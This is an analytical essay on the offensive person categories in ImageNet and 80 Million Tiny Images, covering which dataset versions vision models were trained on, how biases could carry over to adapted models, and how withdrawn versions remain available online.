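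They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman", a woman holding a child a "mother", or somebody playing a piano a "rock star". Each picture shows what someone is doing or who is with them, but the label classifies them as a kind of person. They admit that surroundings can be decent evidence, since someone on a bus at eight on a Tuesday morning may well be a commuter, but they object that ImageNet attaches the word to the person instead of the scene.

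Labels often have some of the three attributes in the definition but not others. Being a grandmother is fairly permanent, but a photograph can't show it. A scuba diver is easy to see, but she stops being one, in ImageNet's sense, when she takes off the tank. The argument is strongest against labels like "grandma", which depend on a fact that isn't in the picture. It is weaker against "skier", because reading that label as "a person who is skiing here" involves no mistake about anybody's identity, and nothing in a classifier prevents that reading. The maintainers had a similar idea when they wondered about replacing "basketball player" with a phrase for a person and a ball.

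Luccioni and Crawford also argue on moral grounds that labelling people's identities without their consent deprives them of agency and dignity, whether or not the label is accurate. They ask whether the adults and children in the pictures, some of them naked or unconscious, would have agreed to be in such a popular dataset. This is part of why they object to calling the categories safe. They are also suspicious of imageability, which they think the maintainers borrowed only because it let them quantify something subjective.

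The maintainers had already conceded much of this in their caveats about "safe" labels and imageability. They rejected 2,674 categories and concluded that "at most" 158 should remain, but they did not claim that those 158 were good. They asked whether even the Queen of England was an acceptable category for a program to recognise.

But few people who download a dataset read the paper about it. ImageNet's notice of the 2021 release links to the paper and describes the deleted categories as potentially problematic, but it has no warning about those that stayed. A user could reasonably assume that the maintainers had approved the remaining categories and their pictures, even though nobody had checked most of the pictures since workers first voted on them.

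Luccioni and Crawford want ethics boards to review datasets as they review experiments on people. They also praise Casual Conversations, a dataset of people who agreed to take part, were paid, and stated their own age and gender, and call it one of the "first steps". "Excavating AI" left open whether a dataset made with consent would satisfy Crawford, and this praise partly answers that question. But she and Luccioni also hope that future datasets won't assign categories to people at all, and Casual Conversations has categories for gender and age. The two positions are consistent only if what matters is who assigns the categories. In that case, "essentialism" is a slightly misleading name for their objection, since a person who ticks "female" on a form has also chosen from a fixed list.

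### Which versions the models learned from

Deleting categories from the official dataset does not affect developers who use another copy. To find out which copies developers used, Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models from PyTorch Image Models (timm), which they describe as the largest library devoted to pretrained vision models. The models belong to 14 families, each with a shared design. Models in a family usually come from the same team and use the same data, so the table also counts families.

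| Version of ImageNet | Models | Families | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's copy | 32 | 5 | 21,843 |
| Fall 2011 | 24 | 5 | 21,841 |
| Microsoft's copy | 6 | 1 | 21,841 |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 2 | 2 | 11,221 |
| Winter 2021 | 1 | 1 | 19,167 |

Google's copy is the Fall 2011 version with two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's is the same version with the labels in a different order. So 62 of the 65 models were trained on all 2,832 person categories, including the slurs.

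The two models trained on ImageNet-21K-P learned from some of the deleted categories. Ridnik and colleagues made this version in 2021 by dropping every category with fewer than 500 images, to make training faster. They chose categories by size, so a slur with enough pictures would have stayed. Hugging Face's *imagenet w21 p*, made by running the same procedure on the Winter 2021 version, has 10,450 categories, 771 fewer than ImageNet-21K-P. If the procedure was identical, ImageNet-21K-P included about 771 categories that the maintainers removed.

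Only MViTv2, a model from 2022, used the Winter 2021 version. Luccioni and Crawford count 20 models trained after its release and conclude that the field has not adopted it. The true count may be higher, which would strengthen their conclusion, because they seem to date some models by the year of design rather than the year of training. For example, they date one model to 2019, although it was trained on ImageNet-21K-P, which didn't exist until 2021.

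They don't establish why developers stayed with the old version, but there are likely reasons other than wanting to keep categories such as "losers". Google and Microsoft had their own copies before the maintainers released a replacement, so they didn't need to return to the official website. A team that wants to show that its new design is better than an old one also has a good reason to train both on the same data. If the old model learned from 21,841 categories and the new one from 19,167, a critic could attribute the difference in scores to the data.

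A developer who switched from the old version to the Winter 2021 version would probably not lose much accuracy. The Winter 2021 version kept about 93% of the images. According to Luccioni and Crawford, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K-P, which has only about half the categories and 87% of the images, did as well as models pretrained on the whole dataset, or better. The two reduced versions aren't directly comparable, because Ridnik and colleagues dropped the smallest categories to make ImageNet-21K-P, while the maintainers dropped some large ones.

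The survey covers one public library and includes no designs after 2023. It can't show what data goes into companies' products, and Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge that they can't know how many commercial systems were trained on ImageNet. It also doesn't count how often people use each model, though they mention that people download such models tens of thousands of times.

### What a later model could inherit

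Most people who download these models adapt them to another task, usually by replacing the last stage and keeping the rest. The earlier stages turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features. The last stage then scores each label using a separate set of weights. For "snob", it multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight and adds up the results.

The label disappears with those weights. The adapted model also has no record of WordNet's links or glosses, which were never used in training. Someone who suspected the features contained something about snobs would have trouble finding it without the discarded weights. But if a developer publishes the model with its original last stage, anyone can run it and get the old labels, much as users of ImageNet Roulette did.

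The features can still reflect the labels, because training adjusted them to make the labels easier to tell apart. If the pictures under an ethnic slur had little in common except dark skin, training would favour features that respond to dark skin. If a company later adapted the model to sort job applicants by its own past decisions, and those decisions had been unfair to Black applicants, the new last stage could use these features to reproduce the unfairness. The unfairness would come from the company's decisions, and the pretraining would only have made it easier to learn.

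This effect may be small. The deleted categories had about 7% of the images, and a model can learn to detect skin colour from the rest, since people appear throughout the dataset. Further training also changes the features to suit the new task. But the deleted categories made up about 12% of the labels, and a model could tell many of them apart only by the appearance of the people in them.

A direct test would be simple but expensive. A team could train the same network on the Fall 2011 and Winter 2021 versions, adapt both to the same job and compare their errors on different groups of people. It would also need to train a third network on the old version minus a million random pictures of other things, to check that any difference didn't come from having less data. It would have to repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data never give quite the same model.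 Finally, it would need test pictures with reliable information about who is in them. The maintainers collected such information for ImageNet but kept it private.

Neither the maintainers nor Luccioni and Crawford report a test like this. In the closest experiment, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) found that models pretrained on the challenge subset with obscured faces did about as well on four other tasks as models pretrained on the original images. That measures how useful the features are, not how models that use them treat people, and the subset has only three categories of person. Luccioni and Crawford are therefore right to write only that ImageNet's biases "could be transmitted" to models. This is plausible, but they have not measured the size of the effect.

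### What the hosts offer now

In August 2026, ImageNet's *Download* page offered the full dataset to people who logged in or requested access and agreed to its terms. According to Luccioni and Crawford, the Winter 2021 version is the only official full version on the site. They say the site also has ImageNet-21K-P, but they don't make clear whether this is the version with 11,221 categories or a smaller one made after the removal.

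Hugging Face also hosts a copy of the Winter 2021 version, without about 2,000 very small images. The copy comes from the developers of timm, the library in which Luccioni and Crawford found only one model trained on that version. Users have to accept the terms of access before downloading it. According to the page, this release has 2,674 fewer classes because of concerns about them.

The old version is also easy to find. Academic Torrents is a website where researchers share large files, which users download from one another's computers. In May 2026 it still listed *Imagenet Full (Fall 2011 release)*, by Deng, Dong and colleagues, at 1.31 terabytes, as well as their *ImageNet21K (Winter 2021 Release)*, at 1.19 terabytes. The "superseded" field in the old version's record is blank. A student who found that record first would not learn from it that the maintainers had withdrawn the dataset,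 or why.

Both records list ImageNet's builders as authors, but they may not have uploaded the files. The old record also reproduces ImageNet's terms of access, which allow a researcher to share the data with colleagues who accept the same terms. This may be how many copies spread. The terms also allow Princeton and Stanford to end anyone's access "at any time", so the universities could tell researchers to stop using the Fall 2011 version. It would be hard to enforce this against people who had downloaded it from strangers.

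Luccioni and Crawford make the more modest recommendation that hosts state clearly which version they have and whether its makers have withdrawn it. They found 25 versions of ImageNet in TensorFlow Datasets, another popular library. A developer who says a model was trained on "ImageNet-21K" could mean a dataset with 2,832 person categories or one with 158.

### Other datasets that took nouns from WordNet

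Yang and colleagues name three other datasets that use parts of WordNet's vocabulary: Places (pictures of scenes), Visual Genome (detailed descriptions of pictures), and ShapeNet (three-dimensional models). They don't say whether any of the three took words for people, which would have been of little use in a collection of scenes or objects.

80 Million Tiny Images did include WordNet's labels for people. Researchers at MIT and New York University published it in 2008, a year before ImageNet. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes how they extracted every non-abstract noun from WordNet and sent each one to seven image search engines. Over eight months, they collected 79,302,017 pictures for 75,062 nouns and shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels.

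Their only stated test was that a noun shouldn't be abstract. Like ImageNet's use of concrete nouns, this test allows every word for a person, and they don't mention even searching the glosses for warnings. The part of WordNet's tree that they print includes "person", "scientist", "artist" and "capitalist".

They also didn't pay anyone to check the pictures, so each picture's label was the search term that had found it. They labelled a sample of 3,526 images by hand and estimated that about 44% of the pictures beyond the first hundred results matched the search term. They accepted this because their program labelled a new picture by finding similar ones in the collection and looking at their labels. Wrong labels would matter less if the program used WordNet's links to combine related words. Pictures labelled with a dozen different nouns for people, from insults to "scientist", could all support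 the answer "person".

The collection stayed online until the summer of 2020. The Next Web (2020) reports that MIT withdrew it after *The Register*, a technology news site, alerted the university. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman apologised in a statement for the derogatory categories and offensive images, which they called "a consequence of the automated data collection procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet". They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. The number of nouns is 53,464 in their letter, as quoted by Fox News, but 75,062 in their paper.

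ImageNet's maintainers had edited their dataset, whereas Torralba and his colleagues withdrew all of theirs. They explained that it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to inspect properly. In the original paper they had reported that people could identify the type of scene in colour pictures of this size more than 80% of the time, but recognising a street is easier than spotting everything that might offend someone. Deleting the offensive nouns would not have required looking at the pictures, but with labels this unreliable, many offensive pictures would have remained under harmless words.

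Some pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images were already in use without WordNet's labels. CIFAR-10, a small dataset that researchers still use to test classifiers, consists of pictures that its makers took from that collection and re-sorted into ten categories because the original labels were unreliable.

The full collection is also still available. In May 2026, Academic Torrents listed it as *Tiny Images Dataset* (2020), by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman. The listing included the original description of the dataset's 75,062 nouns, and its "superseded" field was also blank.
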